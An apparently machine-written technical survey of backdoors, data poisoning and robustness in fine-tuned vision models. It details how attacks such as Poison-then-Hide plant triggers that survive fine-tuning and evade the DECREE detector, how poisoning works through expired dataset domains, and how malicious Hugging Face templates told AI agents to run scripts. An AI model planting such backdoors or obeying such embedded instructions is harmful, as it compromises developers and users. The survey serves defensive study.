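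DECREE, a detector for pretrained encoders, looks for that mark by searching for the smallest pattern that gives many different images nearly the same features. It flags the encoder if the pattern's size is less than 10% of the maximum possible. In Liu and Zhang's tests, DECREE detected BadEncoder's backdoors. To evade it, Liu and Zhang repeatedly used PGD during training to find other patterns that made images' features nearly the same, and trained the encoder to treat those patterns as the clean encoder would. The smallest pattern DECREE found was then 22.0% of the maximum size, compared with 22.3% for the clean encoder and 5.1% for the backdoored encoder without this step.

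### What fine-tuning does to a backdoor

If the developer trains only a head, the backbone keeps its backdoor because training doesn't change the backbone's weights. In *Secure Transfer Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a three-layer head on frozen ResNet-18 backbones that carried BadEncoder's backdoor. Across six combinations of pretraining data and later task, the resulting classifiers assigned images with the trigger to the attacker's class 97.6% to 99.6% of the time.

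In the first experiments, reported in *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg planted a backdoor in a network that recognised US traffic signs. They then froze its convolutional layers and retrained the rest on clean images of Swedish signs. The trigger lowered the new network's accuracy by 25% on average, but the attacker did not control what the network predicted instead.

Latent Backdoor, by Yao and colleagues (2019), gave the attacker that control. It ties the trigger to the features of a class that the published model's head doesn't have, such as one person's face. The trigger has no target until a developer adds that class, and the developer's training then completes the backdoor. *Poison-then-Hide*, by Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026), reports that Latent Backdoor's success rate fell from 99% to 0% when the developer trained every layer.

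Jin and colleagues also tested four earlier attacks under full fine-tuning. One task was RESISC, a set of aerial photographs in 45 classes, where a trigger with no effect would appear to succeed about 2% of the time. On a CLIP backbone, the success rate of the FAB attack fell from nearly 100% to 2.0%, so fine-tuning had erased the backdoor. On a ResNet-50, it fell from 97.3% to 22.4%. NeuBA, which succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class, made the ResNet-50 wrong on 97.8% of images before fine-tuning and 7.5% afterwards, the same as its ordinary error rate.

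These results show that ordinary fine-tuning can remove a backdoor, but they may overstate how well it does so, because Jin and colleagues were testing competitors to their own attack and FAB was designed for language models.

### A CLIP encoder that kept its backdoor

Liu and Zhang fine-tuned their backdoored CLIP encoder for three epochs on 30,000 clean photographs from Flickr. This lowered the attack's success rate from 100% to 94.7%, 94.0% and 93.8% on three test sets.

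This figure comes from image captioning, not classification. Liu and Zhang asked LLaVA to caption images with the trigger, and counted a success if the caption mentioned the main subject of the target picture, a cat lying on a carpet. A classifier might behave similarly, since its head would also receive features close to the cat's, but they didn't test one.

The fine-tuning may also have been mild. The cosine similarity between the features of triggered images and those of the target fell only from 0.85 to 0.79. Liu and Zhang don't give the learning rate or training objective, or report how far the weights moved. Training on more photographs of everyday scenes should change CLIP little, whereas adapting it to X-rays would probably change it more. The experiment shows that a short run on clean data doesn't reliably remove a backdoor, but it doesn't show that this backdoor would survive fine-tuning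 for a demanding new task.

### Poison-then-Hide

Jin and colleagues designed Poison-then-Hide to survive full fine-tuning and stay inactive until then. Their attacker can't alter the developer's data or training, but must guess the kind of task and collect similar images. To target a pneumonia detector, for example, the attacker would need some chest X-rays. The attack has three stages:

1. **Choose the trigger.** The attacker fine-tunes ten copies of the clean backbone on the collected images, imitating what the developer will do. Then the attacker searches for one pattern, no larger than 8/255, that makes the fine-tuned copies predict the target class but has no such effect on the original.
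2. **Plant it.** The attacker trains the backbone on the same images, adding the trigger and the target label to 5% of them. Extra loss terms keep the backbone's weights and its outputs on the original task close to what they were.
3. **Hide it.** The attacker continues training with the penalty max(0, 2 + s − m), where s is the target class's score on a triggered image and m is the highest score of any other class. The penalty reaches zero once the target class trails by two points.

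The table shows how often the model assigned triggered images to the target class before and after the developer's full fine-tuning. The last column gives the best result for an earlier attack that also aimed at a chosen class. Camelyon17 contains microscope images of tissue with and without tumours, and its target class is "no tumour".

| Backbone | Task | Classes | Before | After | Best earlier attack, after |
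|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | SVHN (house numbers) | 10 | 7.2% | 54.1% | 53.8% |
| ResNet-50 | RESISC | 45 | 0.01% | 87.1% | 22.4% |
| CLIP | RESISC | 45 | 6.1% | 60.4% | 2.1% |
| ResNet-50 | Camelyon17 | 2 | 57.6% | 97.8% | 97.4% |
| CLIP | Camelyon17 | 2 | 12.9% | 73.3% | 59.9% |

The abstract's figure of "up to 97%" comes from the two-class task, where two earlier attacks did equally well. These rates also count images that already belonged to the target class, so a trigger with no effect would score about 50% on that task. The RESISC results are much stronger evidence, because the earlier attacks mostly failed there and a trigger with no effect would score only about 2%.

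This fine-tuning cut the ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet, its original task, from 75.6% to 29.0%, yet the backdoor survived. CLIP lost less than half a percentage point on ImageNet but kept a weaker backdoor than the ResNet-50. Jin and colleagues suggest that CLIP is harder to attack because its features shift more during fine-tuning, but the ImageNet figures suggest that the ResNet-50's features shifted more.

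The "before" column is less convincing evidence that the backdoor was dormant. At that stage, the model with the ResNet-50 backbone classified only 2.1% of clean RESISC images correctly, which is no better than guessing. If the head can't recognise any class, its failure to produce the target class is little evidence of whether the trigger already changes the features. A better test would be to train a new head on the frozen, hidden backbone.

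Clean accuracy might also have revealed that the ResNet-50 had been tampered with. The hidden version scored 75.6% on ImageNet, while the torchvision library lists about 81% for the original weights it distributes. The hidden CLIP model, however, scored 85.6%, within half a percentage point of an almost unmodified version in the same table.

Jin and colleagues don't know why fine-tuning reactivates the backdoor, and they say their mathematical analysis doesn't explain it. Their experiments do show some of what the attack depends on. Triggers made of random noise or a wave pattern worked after the planting stage, but fine-tuning largely erased their effect. The backdoor also survived better when the backbone had learned the developer's kind of task well during planting. Removing the hiding penalty lowered the final success rate on SVHN only from 59% to 52%, so the penalty, which conceals the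 backdoor, isn't what makes it survive.

### How well the attacker must guess the task

The developer's images don't have to come from the attacker's dataset. In one test, the attacker used RESISC and the developer fine-tuned on UC Merced, another set of aerial photographs. For this test, Jin and colleagues also report a stricter measure, the share of images from other classes that the trigger moved into the target class. It was 87.5% for ResNet-50, 48.9% for CLIP and 39.7% for DINOv2, while no earlier attack exceeded 18%.

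A larger difference in appearance stopped the attack. An attacker with SVHN images achieved 45.2% on the stricter measure when the developer fine-tuned on SVHN, but only 0.04% when the developer used MNIST, which has the same ten digits in handwriting. The attacker therefore has to anticipate both the classes and the appearance of the developer's images.

Fine-tuning can also remove the backdoor if the developer's data includes clean, correctly labeled copies of the images the attacker altered. In a test on RESISC, the attacker had added the trigger to 919 images. When the fine-tuning data included the clean originals of all 919, the attack's success rate fell from 99.7% to zero. When it included a quarter of them, the success rate averaged 47% but varied greatly between runs. But the backdoor survived in the SVHN test with the 45.2% result, even though the developer's data included the images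 the attacker had used.

LoRA offered no clear protection either. In a single run on SVHN, it trained 2.54% of a ResNet-18's weights, and the attack succeeded on 55.0% of images, about the same as after full fine-tuning. One run can't establish how LoRA performs in general, but a backdoor designed for full fine-tuning may also work when the developer trains only a small fraction of the weights.

### Poisoned pretraining data

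An attacker can also plant a backdoor without publishing a model, by tampering with the images someone else will use for pretraining. Large image datasets such as LAION-400M are lists of web addresses and captions, and each developer downloads the images separately, sometimes years after the list was made. If a domain name has expired in the meantime, anyone can buy it and put different images at the listed addresses.

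Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues calculated in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) that $60 would have been enough to control 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, a similar collection, in 2022. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images at roughly 0.15 cents each. A developer could detect replaced images if the dataset's list of image links included a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that changes whenever the file does.

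Poisoning 0.01% of the training data can be enough to plant a backdoor. In 2021, Carlini and Terzis did this to a model trained like CLIP by poisoning 300 of 3 million image-caption pairs. Neither paper tested a complete attack, from an expired domain to a fine-tuned classifier, and poisoning 0.01% of a collection more than 100 times as large might have a different effect.

Poisoning the pretraining data gives the attacker less control than training the backbone directly. Zhang and colleagues tested three attacks that poison pretraining images, again with a frozen backbone and a new head. The attacks succeeded 6.5% to 58.5% of the time, compared with at least 97.6% for BadEncoder. Liu and Zhang tried Carlini and Terzis's method on two CLIP encoders and found that it barely moved the features of triggered images towards those of a chosen picture. In one encoder, the average cosine similarity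 rose from 0.120 to 0.126. A classifier can still misclassify triggered images without a close match, because their features only have to cross into the target class's region.

### Removing a backdoor

A common remedy is to remove part of the network and fine-tune it again. Fine-Pruning switches off channels that respond weakly to clean images, on the theory that the backdoor uses them. When Jin and colleagues pruned a fine-tuned ResNet-50 that contained Poison-then-Hide, the attack's success rate fell from 87% to 20%, but ordinary accuracy also fell, from 93% to 62%. More training on clean data restored the accuracy but raised the attack's success rate to 48%.

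MIMIC, which trains a cleaned copy of the backbone using a reference model, had a similar problem. It reduced the attack's success rate to below 4%, but after further clean fine-tuning the rate rose to between 7% and 47%, depending on the reference model and on when the developer applied the defence. A developer who tests for the backdoor immediately after cleaning may therefore wrongly conclude that it is gone.

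CLIP-Inspector, which reconstructs a likely trigger and uses it to repair the model, worked much better. It flagged all five backdoored CLIP models and cut the attack success rate to 2.15%, about the level of chance, while accuracy stayed at 95%. Jin and colleagues don't report how often it flags clean models, and the method works only on CLIP.

Zhang and colleagues consider a developer who trusts neither the backbone nor the fine-tuning data, and who has only enough computing power to train a small part of the network. Freezing the backbone makes poisoned images harder to find because they stay mixed with the clean ones in the model's features, whereas full training tends to separate them into their own group. In one CIFAR-10 test, a backdoor planted through the fine-tuning data succeeded 92% of the time. It still succeeded 59% to 92% of the time after suspicious images were removed, depending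 on which of six detectors was used.

Their defence, T-Core, starts from what it can identify as clean:

1. **Find a few trustworthy images.** In each class, T-Core selects the 1% of images that belong to the largest cluster at several layers of the network and keep the same neighbours from layer to layer. In 212 of 225 tests, this selection contained no poisoned images.
2. **Add more.** It trains the head on the remaining data and, at the same time, on the trusted images with random wrong labels. This disrupts what the head has learned about clean images, so the images it then gets most wrong are probably clean too. T-Core adds those to the trusted set.
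3. **Sort the backbone's channels.** It adjusts the normalisation layers until the model performs badly, then learns which channels help most to restore accuracy on the trusted images. It keeps about 90% of the channels and resets the rest.
4. **Retrain.** It trains the head and the reset channels on the trusted images, gradually adding others until it has used 90% of the dataset.

When step 3 was tested with clean fine-tuning data, BadEncoder's success rate fell from at least 97.6% to between 0.4% and 3.3%. Zhang and colleagues report rates below 10% for the complete defence, whether the attacker had poisoned the backbone, the data, or both with the same trigger.

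T-Core's effect on accuracy is harder to judge. With one backbone, accuracy on SVHN rose from 65% to 92%, but much of that gain comes from the newly trained channels in T-Core's backbone, since the undefended model's backbone was completely frozen. With another backbone, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 75% to 62%.

T-Core also assumes that most images in each class are clean and that the backdoor relies on channels the clean task doesn't need. Poison-then-Hide challenges the second assumption, because the attacker teaches the backbone the clean task and the backdoor together. Jin and colleagues tested seven defences against their attack, but T-Core wasn't one of them.

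### Malicious models found on Hugging Face

Anyone can publish a pretrained model on the website Hugging Face. On 26 November 2026, the security project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories there. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reports that the scan found five malicious language models with 2,428 downloads between them. Counting these downloads as victims, as the title does, overstates what is known, because one person may download a model several times.

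Two of the five had a Windows remote-control program attached to the end of the model file. The file's chat template, a small script that prepares each conversation for the model, contained an instruction to begin every answer with a command that would unpack and start the program if the user ran it. Templates in the other three contained instructions for AI agents to download and run a script. None of the five relied on a backdoor trained into the weights. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), but a copy of one file was still available on Ollama, another model-hosting site.

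The scan wasn't designed to find trained-in backdoors, so it doesn't measure how common they are. It read 572,184 chat templates without running any models, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). A backbone with a BadEncoder backdoor has the same file structure as a clean one and contains no hidden program or instructions, so finding the backdoor would require examining how the backbone responds to images.

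In May 2026, HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) described a repository that imitated an OpenAI release and had more than 200,000 downloads. Its loading script fetched a program that steals passwords and other data. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that in November the security company JFrog found a supposed Llama model whose files contained no weights but did include a program that steals login details.

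ReversingLabs found malicious Python code inside model files in the PyTorch format. Many vision backbones use the same format, so similar code could reach the developer of an image classifier. The Safetensors format is safer because it stores weights without executable code, and its loader rejects files with extra data at the end. But it does not protect against a backdoor trained into the weights, because the file is still valid.

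## Images damaged by noise, blur and weather

A classifier that nobody has tampered with can still fail when fog, a dirty lens or heavy compression damages the image. Nobody picks this damage to fool the model, so the natural measure of robustness is an average. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define it as

corruption robustness = average over corruptions c of P( f(c(x)) = y )

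where c is a way of damaging an image, such as adding fog, and each c counts in proportion to how often it occurs. Robust accuracy measures the worst case within ε instead.

### Large changes that are hard to see

Ordinary damage often changes pixels by far more than a PGD test allows. For example, a camera setting might add 0.05 to every pixel value on a 0-to-1 scale. Few people would notice without the original beside it, but the change is about 13/255, so a PGD test with ε = 8/255 doesn't include it.

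Blur can change single pixels much more. At a sharp edge between black (0) and white (1), replacing each pixel with the average of itself and its two horizontal neighbours changes the last black pixel to (0 + 0 + 1)/3, or 0.33, a change of 85/255. Even a very weak blur that gives each neighbour 5% of the weight changes that pixel by 13/255. Blur changes almost nothing in smooth areas, but the ℓ∞ distance measures only the largest change.

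Large changes to an image aren't necessarily harmful, though. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, randomly changed the brightness of ImageNet pictures by up to 70%, which shifts a mid-grey pixel by up to 89/255. An ordinary ResNet-50 then misclassified only 10.0% of the images it had previously got right. By contrast, Li and colleagues' fine-tuned models failed on about 90% of images under PGD at 1/255.

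The gradient explains most of this difference. Brightening the whole picture by a small amount α changes the loss by α times the sum of the gradient entries, and positive and negative entries cancel. PGD matches the sign of each pixel change to the sign of its gradient entry, so nothing cancels. If all 150,528 gradient entries for a 224-by-224 image had the same size and random signs, the sum for brightening would be about 388 times the size of one entry (the square root of 150,528), and the sum for PGD would be 150,528 times. PGD would then change the loss roughly 388 times as much for the same ε. Real gradient entries aren't independent, so this is only a rough guide.

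### ImageNet-C and mean corruption error

Hendrycks and Dietterich built the standard test for this kind of damage, ImageNet-C. It applies 15 types of corruption to ImageNet's validation images:

| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise (as in low light), shot noise, impulse noise |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

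Each type has five levels of severity, which makes 75 versions of every image. Some types harm every model more than others, so the benchmark compares a model's errors with those of AlexNet, an early convolutional network. If E(s, c) is the error rate under corruption c at severity s, the corruption error of a model f is

CE(c) = [ E(1, c) + … + E(5, c) for f ] / [ E(1, c) + … + E(5, c) for AlexNet ]

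The mean corruption error (mCE) averages the corruption error (CE) over the 15 corruption types. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100% by definition. A ResNet-50 trained on clean ImageNet images scores 76.7%, with a CE of 57% for brightness and 89% for frosted glass.

A model can lower its mCE by making fewer errors on all images. Relative mCE corrects for this by subtracting the clean error rate from every E(s, c), for both the model and AlexNet, before dividing. ResNet-50 scores 105.0% on this measure. Its clean error rate is 23.9%, compared with AlexNet's 43.5%, but corruption raises its error rate slightly more than AlexNet's.

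The mCE gives every corruption the same weight, although fog affects harbour cameras more often than hospital scanners. ImageNet-C's pictures are also of little use to a developer whose classifier recognises bird species. That developer can run the benchmark's public code on their own test images and weight the results by how likely each corruption is in use. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that any baseline can replace AlexNet, and with a baseline that is always wrong, the mCE is just the average error rate.

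The downloadable ImageNet-C images are lightly compressed JPEGs, so even the "Gaussian noise" set contains some compression damage. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) reports that the added compression lowers accuracy on several of the corruptions. Scores from the downloaded files therefore shouldn't be compared with scores from images corrupted in memory.

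### Changes of style after fine-tuning

Li and colleagues left corrupted images to future work, but they did test changes in image style, which also involve no attacker. They used DomainNet, which contains pictures of the same kinds of object in six styles, including photographs, clip art, infographics and quick drawings. They fine-tuned each model on one style and measured its accuracy on the others.

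Accuracy on the unseen styles rose early in fine-tuning, then levelled off below ordinary accuracy. Both slipped a little late in training, but accuracy on the unseen styles didn't fall steadily the way accuracy under PGD did. Peak accuracy on the unseen styles averaged 61% for linear probing and 73% for full fine-tuning. The other five methods did about equally well, and better than linear probing.

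Models fine-tuned on photographs reached 64% on the other five styles, while models fine-tuned on quick drawings reached 72%. The two groups were tested on different styles, so the gap doesn't show that drawings are better training data. Of the two, only the photograph group was tested on drawings, which may well be the hardest of the six styles.

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) had found the opposite ranking. It compared full fine-tuning with linear probing on ten pairs of datasets, each with one set for fine-tuning and another that differed from it in style, source or content. On new images like the training data, full fine-tuning averaged 85% accuracy and linear probing 83%. On the shifted images, full fine-tuning averaged 59% and linear probing 66%.

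Their explanation is that full fine-tuning distorts the backbone's features. A simplified version of their example has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and a correct answer of y = 2x₁ + 2x₂. The pretrained backbone computes one feature, x₁ + x₂, so a head that multiplies it by 2 gives the right answer for every input. But x₂ is 0 in every training example.

- **Linear probing** leaves the feature alone and learns the multiplier 2. The model is also right on new inputs where x₂ isn't 0.
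- **Full fine-tuning** starts with a multiplier of 0, then adjusts the multiplier and the feature's weight on x₁ together until their product is 2. The weight on x₂ never moves, because x₂ is always 0 in training and its gradient is therefore 0. With very small steps, training ends with the feature 1.60x₁ + x₂ and the multiplier 1.25. The model computes 2x₁ + 1.25x₂, which fits the training data perfectly and is wrong elsewhere.

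The backbone was perfect at the start, and fine-tuning made it worse. Stopping early doesn't help in this example, because the multiplier stays below 1.25 until the end. Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this result for two-layer linear networks. In their experiments on real networks, full fine-tuning also changed features more for images like the training data than for shifted images, as the theory predicts.

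The example also suggests a remedy. If the multiplier is already 2 when full fine-tuning begins, the training error is zero and the weights don't change. Kumar and colleagues therefore train the head first, with the backbone frozen, and then update all the weights. On average, this method was 10 points more accurate than ordinary full fine-tuning on shifted images and 1 point more accurate on unshifted ones. The first stage adds little computation.

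Kumar and colleagues expect linear probing to beat full fine-tuning only when the pretrained features are good and the shift is large, which may explain why Li and colleagues' results differ. When Kumar and colleagues used an older backbone with weaker features, or a test set very close to the training data, full fine-tuning could do better on the shifted images too. Li and colleagues' backbone learned from ImageNet-21k, which may have given it poor features for infographics and drawings. Adapting those features could then improve accuracy more than distorting them reduces it. Linear probing may also have been less accurate on the training style, and Li and colleagues found that accuracy on unseen styles closely tracks ordinary accuracy. DomainNet was one of Kumar and colleagues' ten shifts, so the choice of dataset alone doesn't explain the disagreement. Nobody has settled the question by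 running both backbones through the same test.

### Style and corruption are different problems

Zimmerli and colleagues' results show that accuracy on new styles often doesn't predict accuracy on damaged images. They tested 36 models on ImageNet-C (with four extra corruption types) and on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sketches and other renditions of ImageNet classes. The table shows each model's failure rate, the share of its clean accuracy that it lost. For the rows marked "frozen", they trained only a linear head.

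| Model | Training images | Mildest corruption | Severest corruption | Average corruption | New styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.2 million | 16.4% | 65.4% | 39.3% | 56.5% |
| MAE, frozen | 1.2 million | 30.3% | 81.7% | 56.9% | 76.3% |
| DINO, frozen | 1.2 million | 11.7% | 63.8% | 35.5% | 61.6% |
| BEiT v2, fine-tuned | 1.2 million | 7.7% | 36.2% | 19.6% | 35.2% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 2 billion | 15.0% | 63.1% | 37.5% | 19.5% |
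| SigLIP-B | 22 billion | 14.0% | 63.1% | 37.5% | 8.0% |
| DINOv2, largest | 142 million | 3.3% | 19.0% | 9.6% | 17.9% |

CLIP and SigLIP, which learn from images paired with text, lose about as much accuracy to corruption as a ResNet-50 does, but they are far more robust to new styles. Zimmerli and colleagues suggest that large web collections contain many paintings and sketches but few images with this kind of noise or blur. Li and colleagues' DomainNet results are therefore weak evidence of how their models would perform on images affected by fog or a dirty lens.

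Model size seems to matter more than the amount of training data. The four DINOv2 models were trained on the same 142 million images, and their average failure rate under corruption fell from 28.3% for the smallest to 9.6% for the largest. Across all 36 models and six kinds of test, a tenfold increase in training data was associated with a failure rate 3.2 percentage points lower. After Zimmerli and colleagues adjusted for the larger models having larger datasets, that difference shrank to about half a point, compared with 12.5 points for a tenfold increase in model size.

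The table provides weaker evidence on whether to freeze a backbone or fine-tune it. The fine-tuned BEiT v2 lost about half as much accuracy as the frozen DINO model, which is of similar size, but the two were also pretrained differently. A cleaner comparison is with a second BEiT v2 model, which was fine-tuned on ImageNet-21k before the final fine-tuning on ImageNet. Its average failure rate was 16.8%, compared with 19.6% for the first BEiT v2.

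These figures don't measure resistance to an attacker, because Zimmerli and colleagues ran no gradient-based attacks. The smallest DINOv2 model kept more than 70% of its accuracy on corrupted images, but an attack by Pulfer and colleagues cut the accuracy of a classifier built on a small DINOv2 backbone to 0.1%.

### Fine-tuning on damaged images

A developer who knows what damage to expect can add it to the fine-tuning data. Zimmerli and colleagues did this with a ResNet-50, covering half of its training images with faint coloured polygons. They then tested it on ten easy classes, using a denser pattern at twice the opacity. The fine-tuned model was 87% accurate, compared with 26% for the original ResNet-50 and 93% for six human volunteers. The protection extended to polygons of other shapes and sizes but weakened when the colours were new.

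Other kinds of damage show the same limit. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite a 2016 finding by Vasiljevic and colleagues that fine-tuning on one type of blur wasn't enough to handle other types. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* reports that training with Gaussian noise significantly lowered accuracy under severe fog and contrast changes, which a test with noise alone would have missed.

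Evening out each image's local contrast before classification gave a smaller but broader benefit. Hendrycks and Dietterich fine-tuned a whole ResNet-50 for five epochs on images preprocessed this way. Its mCE fell from 76.7% to 74.5%, with slight improvements on nearly all corruptions and no loss of clean accuracy.

### Corruptions and attacks on the same models

Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero (2026), in *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging*, tested the same models against corruptions, FGSM and PGD. They trained four small networks on seven medical datasets, with 50 images per class. The corruptions were noise, blur, brightness and contrast changes, JPEG compression, and blanked-out patches. Both attacks used budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. These networks had no pretrained backbone, so the results apply to fine-tuned models only by analogy.

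Each of the four networks is scored by its average rank across the datasets, where 1 is best and 4 is worst. ZACH-ViT, a transformer that ignores where each patch lies in the image, came first under corruptions (1.57) and FGSM (2.00) but second under PGD (2.29). ABMIL, which pools features from separate parts of the image, came third under corruptions (3.14), last under FGSM (3.00) and first under PGD (2.00). A developer who chose by PGD score would have picked ABMIL, one of the two weaker models for blurred or compressed scans.

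The lead under PGD is thin. A gap of 0.29 in the average rank over seven datasets amounts to just two places in total. The shares of clean performance that each model kept are more informative:

| Model | Corruptions | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABMIL | 96% | 31% | 30% |
| ZACH-ViT | 92% | 23% | 18% |

ABMIL kept a larger share of its clean score in every test, including the corruption test where it ranked lower, because its clean score was lower on most datasets. Its score also barely fell when the attack went from one step to ten. Its loss function may be so close to linear that one step is enough, or PGD may be failing on it. A gradient-free attack such as Square could help distinguish these explanations.

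### When an attacker chooses the weather

An attacker who can edit an image before submitting it can also add fog or snow, and can choose the version that does the most harm. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, turned several corruptions into attacks. Each one follows the gradient as PGD does, but adjusts the settings of the corruption instead of separate pixel values:

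- **Fog:** the attack adjusts the numbers that a standard graphics algorithm uses to draw the fog, and so decides where it is thick or thin.
- **Snow:** the flakes cover small regions at random positions, and the attack adjusts their brightness and direction.
- **Elastic distortion:** the attack chooses how far to move each pixel sideways and up or down, up to a limit, then smooths these movements so that the picture bends like rubber.

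Random versions of these effects barely affected the classifiers in their examples. Optimised snow did more damage than random snow, even when the optimised snow was lighter.

Croce and Hein (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, ran these attacks on CIFAR-10 models. The table shows the accuracy of a normally trained network with no defence. Gabor noise is a pattern of fine stripes, and the JPEG attack alters the frequencies stored in a compressed image.

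| Damage | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 94.4% |
| Random common corruptions, on average | 71.6% |
| Optimised fog | 47.3% |
| Optimised Gabor noise | 35.0% |
| Optimised snow | 3.9% |
| Optimised elastic distortion | 0.2% |
| Optimised JPEG changes | 0.0% |

The gap between 71.6% and the lower rows isn't due only to choosing the worst case. The random corruptions come from a different benchmark, with other types and severities, so some of the optimised corruptions may be stronger. The network also had no pretrained backbone, and CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018) found that corruption results on images of this size don't predict results on larger ones.

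Kang and colleagues' tests on larger images gave similar results. Their score compares a model's accuracy under an attack with the best accuracy achieved by a model trained against that attack, averaged over six attack strengths. A score of 100 means the model does as well as the specially trained ones. An undefended ResNet-50 scored 15.8 for fog, 11.9 for snow and 24.9 for elastic distortion, although it classified 94.2% of clean images correctly.

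Pretraining on more data helped only a little. ResNeXt-101, a larger network, scored 14.1 for fog and 12.4 for snow, and 26.2 and 20.3 when pretrained on about a billion images. AugMix, which trains on random blends of altered copies of each image, raised the ResNet-50's scores to 28.6 and 24.7 with far less computation.

An attacker can exploit ordinary damage without gradients or any other knowledge of the model, by trying random corruptions on each image until one causes an error. For a model that is 71.6% accurate under random corruption, ten queries per image would leave only 0.716¹⁰, or about 3.5%, of images correctly classified every time if the failures were independent. The true figure would be higher because some images withstand much more damage than others. A developer who expects attackers should also record how many images the model classifies correctly under every corruption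 in the test set, since average accuracy doesn't show this.

### Wrong labels in the fine-tuning data

Training data can also contain accidental damage. People who label thousands of bird photographs will mislabel the species in some of them. For a head on a frozen backbone, a fish photograph labeled "dog" has the same effect as a feature-collision poison, because both pair fish features with the label "dog".

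In Shafahi and colleagues' poisoning experiment, a single poisoned example lowered test accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points on average, which suggests that one honest mistake in the training data does little overall harm.

Scattered label errors do less harm than consistent ones. If a share q of the labels is wrong and the errors are spread evenly over the other K − 1 classes, the correct label is still the most common as long as q is below (K − 1)/K, which is 90% for ten classes. If people always confuse one sparrow with the same other species, the wrong label becomes the most common once q passes 50%. A model that memorises individual labels can make mistakes well below either limit.

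PGD can't reveal these errors because it treats the test labels as correct. Ordinary accuracy won't either if the same people labelled the test images and made the same consistent mistakes.

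## Whether robustness to one threat carries over to another

Training a classifier to withstand PGD sometimes helps it cope with fog, poisoned data or backdoors, but it can also make the model easier to backdoor. Much of the evidence comes from networks trained from scratch, so it applies less directly to fine-tuned models.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Adversarial training looks for weights θ that work well on the worst image within the budget:

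min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the change δ that raises the loss most. Nobody can solve this exactly for a deep network, so training approximates it with a few steps of PGD against the current weights. The outer minimization is ordinary training on the resulting images. With seven PGD steps, each update takes about eight gradient computations instead of one.

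In transfer learning, adversarial training can take place during pretraining, which produces a robust backbone, during fine-tuning, or during both. In adversarial fine-tuning, θ covers only the weights that the fine-tuning method changes, but the attack still runs through the whole model.

### What a new task inherits from a robust backbone

Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially robust transfer learning*, froze a robust ImageNet ResNet-50 and trained a new head on clean CIFAR-10 images. The classifier was 22.7% accurate under 20-step PGD with ε = 5/255, compared with 0.01% for one built on an ordinary backbone. Its clean accuracy was about two points lower than the ordinary classifier's. The robust backbone had been about 27% accurate under PGD on ImageNet, so most of its robustness carried over. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 from scratch gave 53.1% accuracy under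 PGD.

The inherited robustness depends on leaving the backbone unchanged. In *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a robust Swin transformer on clean images with several methods. The table shows accuracy without an attack and under ten-step PGD with ε = 8/255.

| Method | Caltech-256, clean | Caltech-256, PGD | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, PGD |
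|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 85.0% | 47.1% | 90.3% | 21.9% |
| LoRA | 87.2% | 1.5% | 98.5% | 13.5% |
| Adapters | 87.4% | 3.9% | 98.7% | 4.3% |
| BitFit | 88.5% | 0.8% | 98.8% | 7.1% |
| Full fine-tuning | 87.9% | 0.2% | 98.7% | 0.9% |

BitFit changes only the bias terms inside the backbone, yet on Caltech-256 it lost almost as much robustness as full fine-tuning. Training a small share of the weights therefore does not guarantee that the model keeps its robust features.

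Shafahi and colleagues found a partial remedy. They fine-tuned the whole network with a penalty for moving each image's features away from those the robust backbone had produced. In a transfer from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD was 0.6% with a negligible penalty and 17.6% with a stronger one. The stronger penalty gave about the same PGD accuracy as freezing the backbone, and clean accuracy was seven points higher.

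Because of gradient masking, a head with five hidden layers on an ordinary backbone appeared to have 6.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 under PGD, but an attack with a different loss reduced it to zero.

### Adversarial training during fine-tuning

Hua and colleagues also adversarially fine-tuned ordinary and robust backbones. On CIFAR-10, a fully fine-tuned ViT-Base reached 50.5% accuracy under PGD from an ordinary ImageNet backbone and 51.6% from a robust one, so the robust backbone made little difference. On Caltech-256, which has less than a third as many training images, the accuracies were 25.9% and 36.7%. A CLIP backbone, pretrained on far more data but without adversarial training, reached only 5.3%.

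With linear probing, robustness depends almost entirely on the backbone, because a linear head can't repair features that an attacker can freely change. Adversarial training of the head alone gave 0.5% on Caltech-256 with the ordinary ViT and 48.2% with the robust one.

Hua and colleagues conclude that parameter-efficient methods need a robust backbone, but some of their comparisons are unfair to the ordinary backbone. LoRA on the ordinary ViT had 1.0% clean accuracy on Caltech-256, so training had failed altogether, and different settings might have done better.

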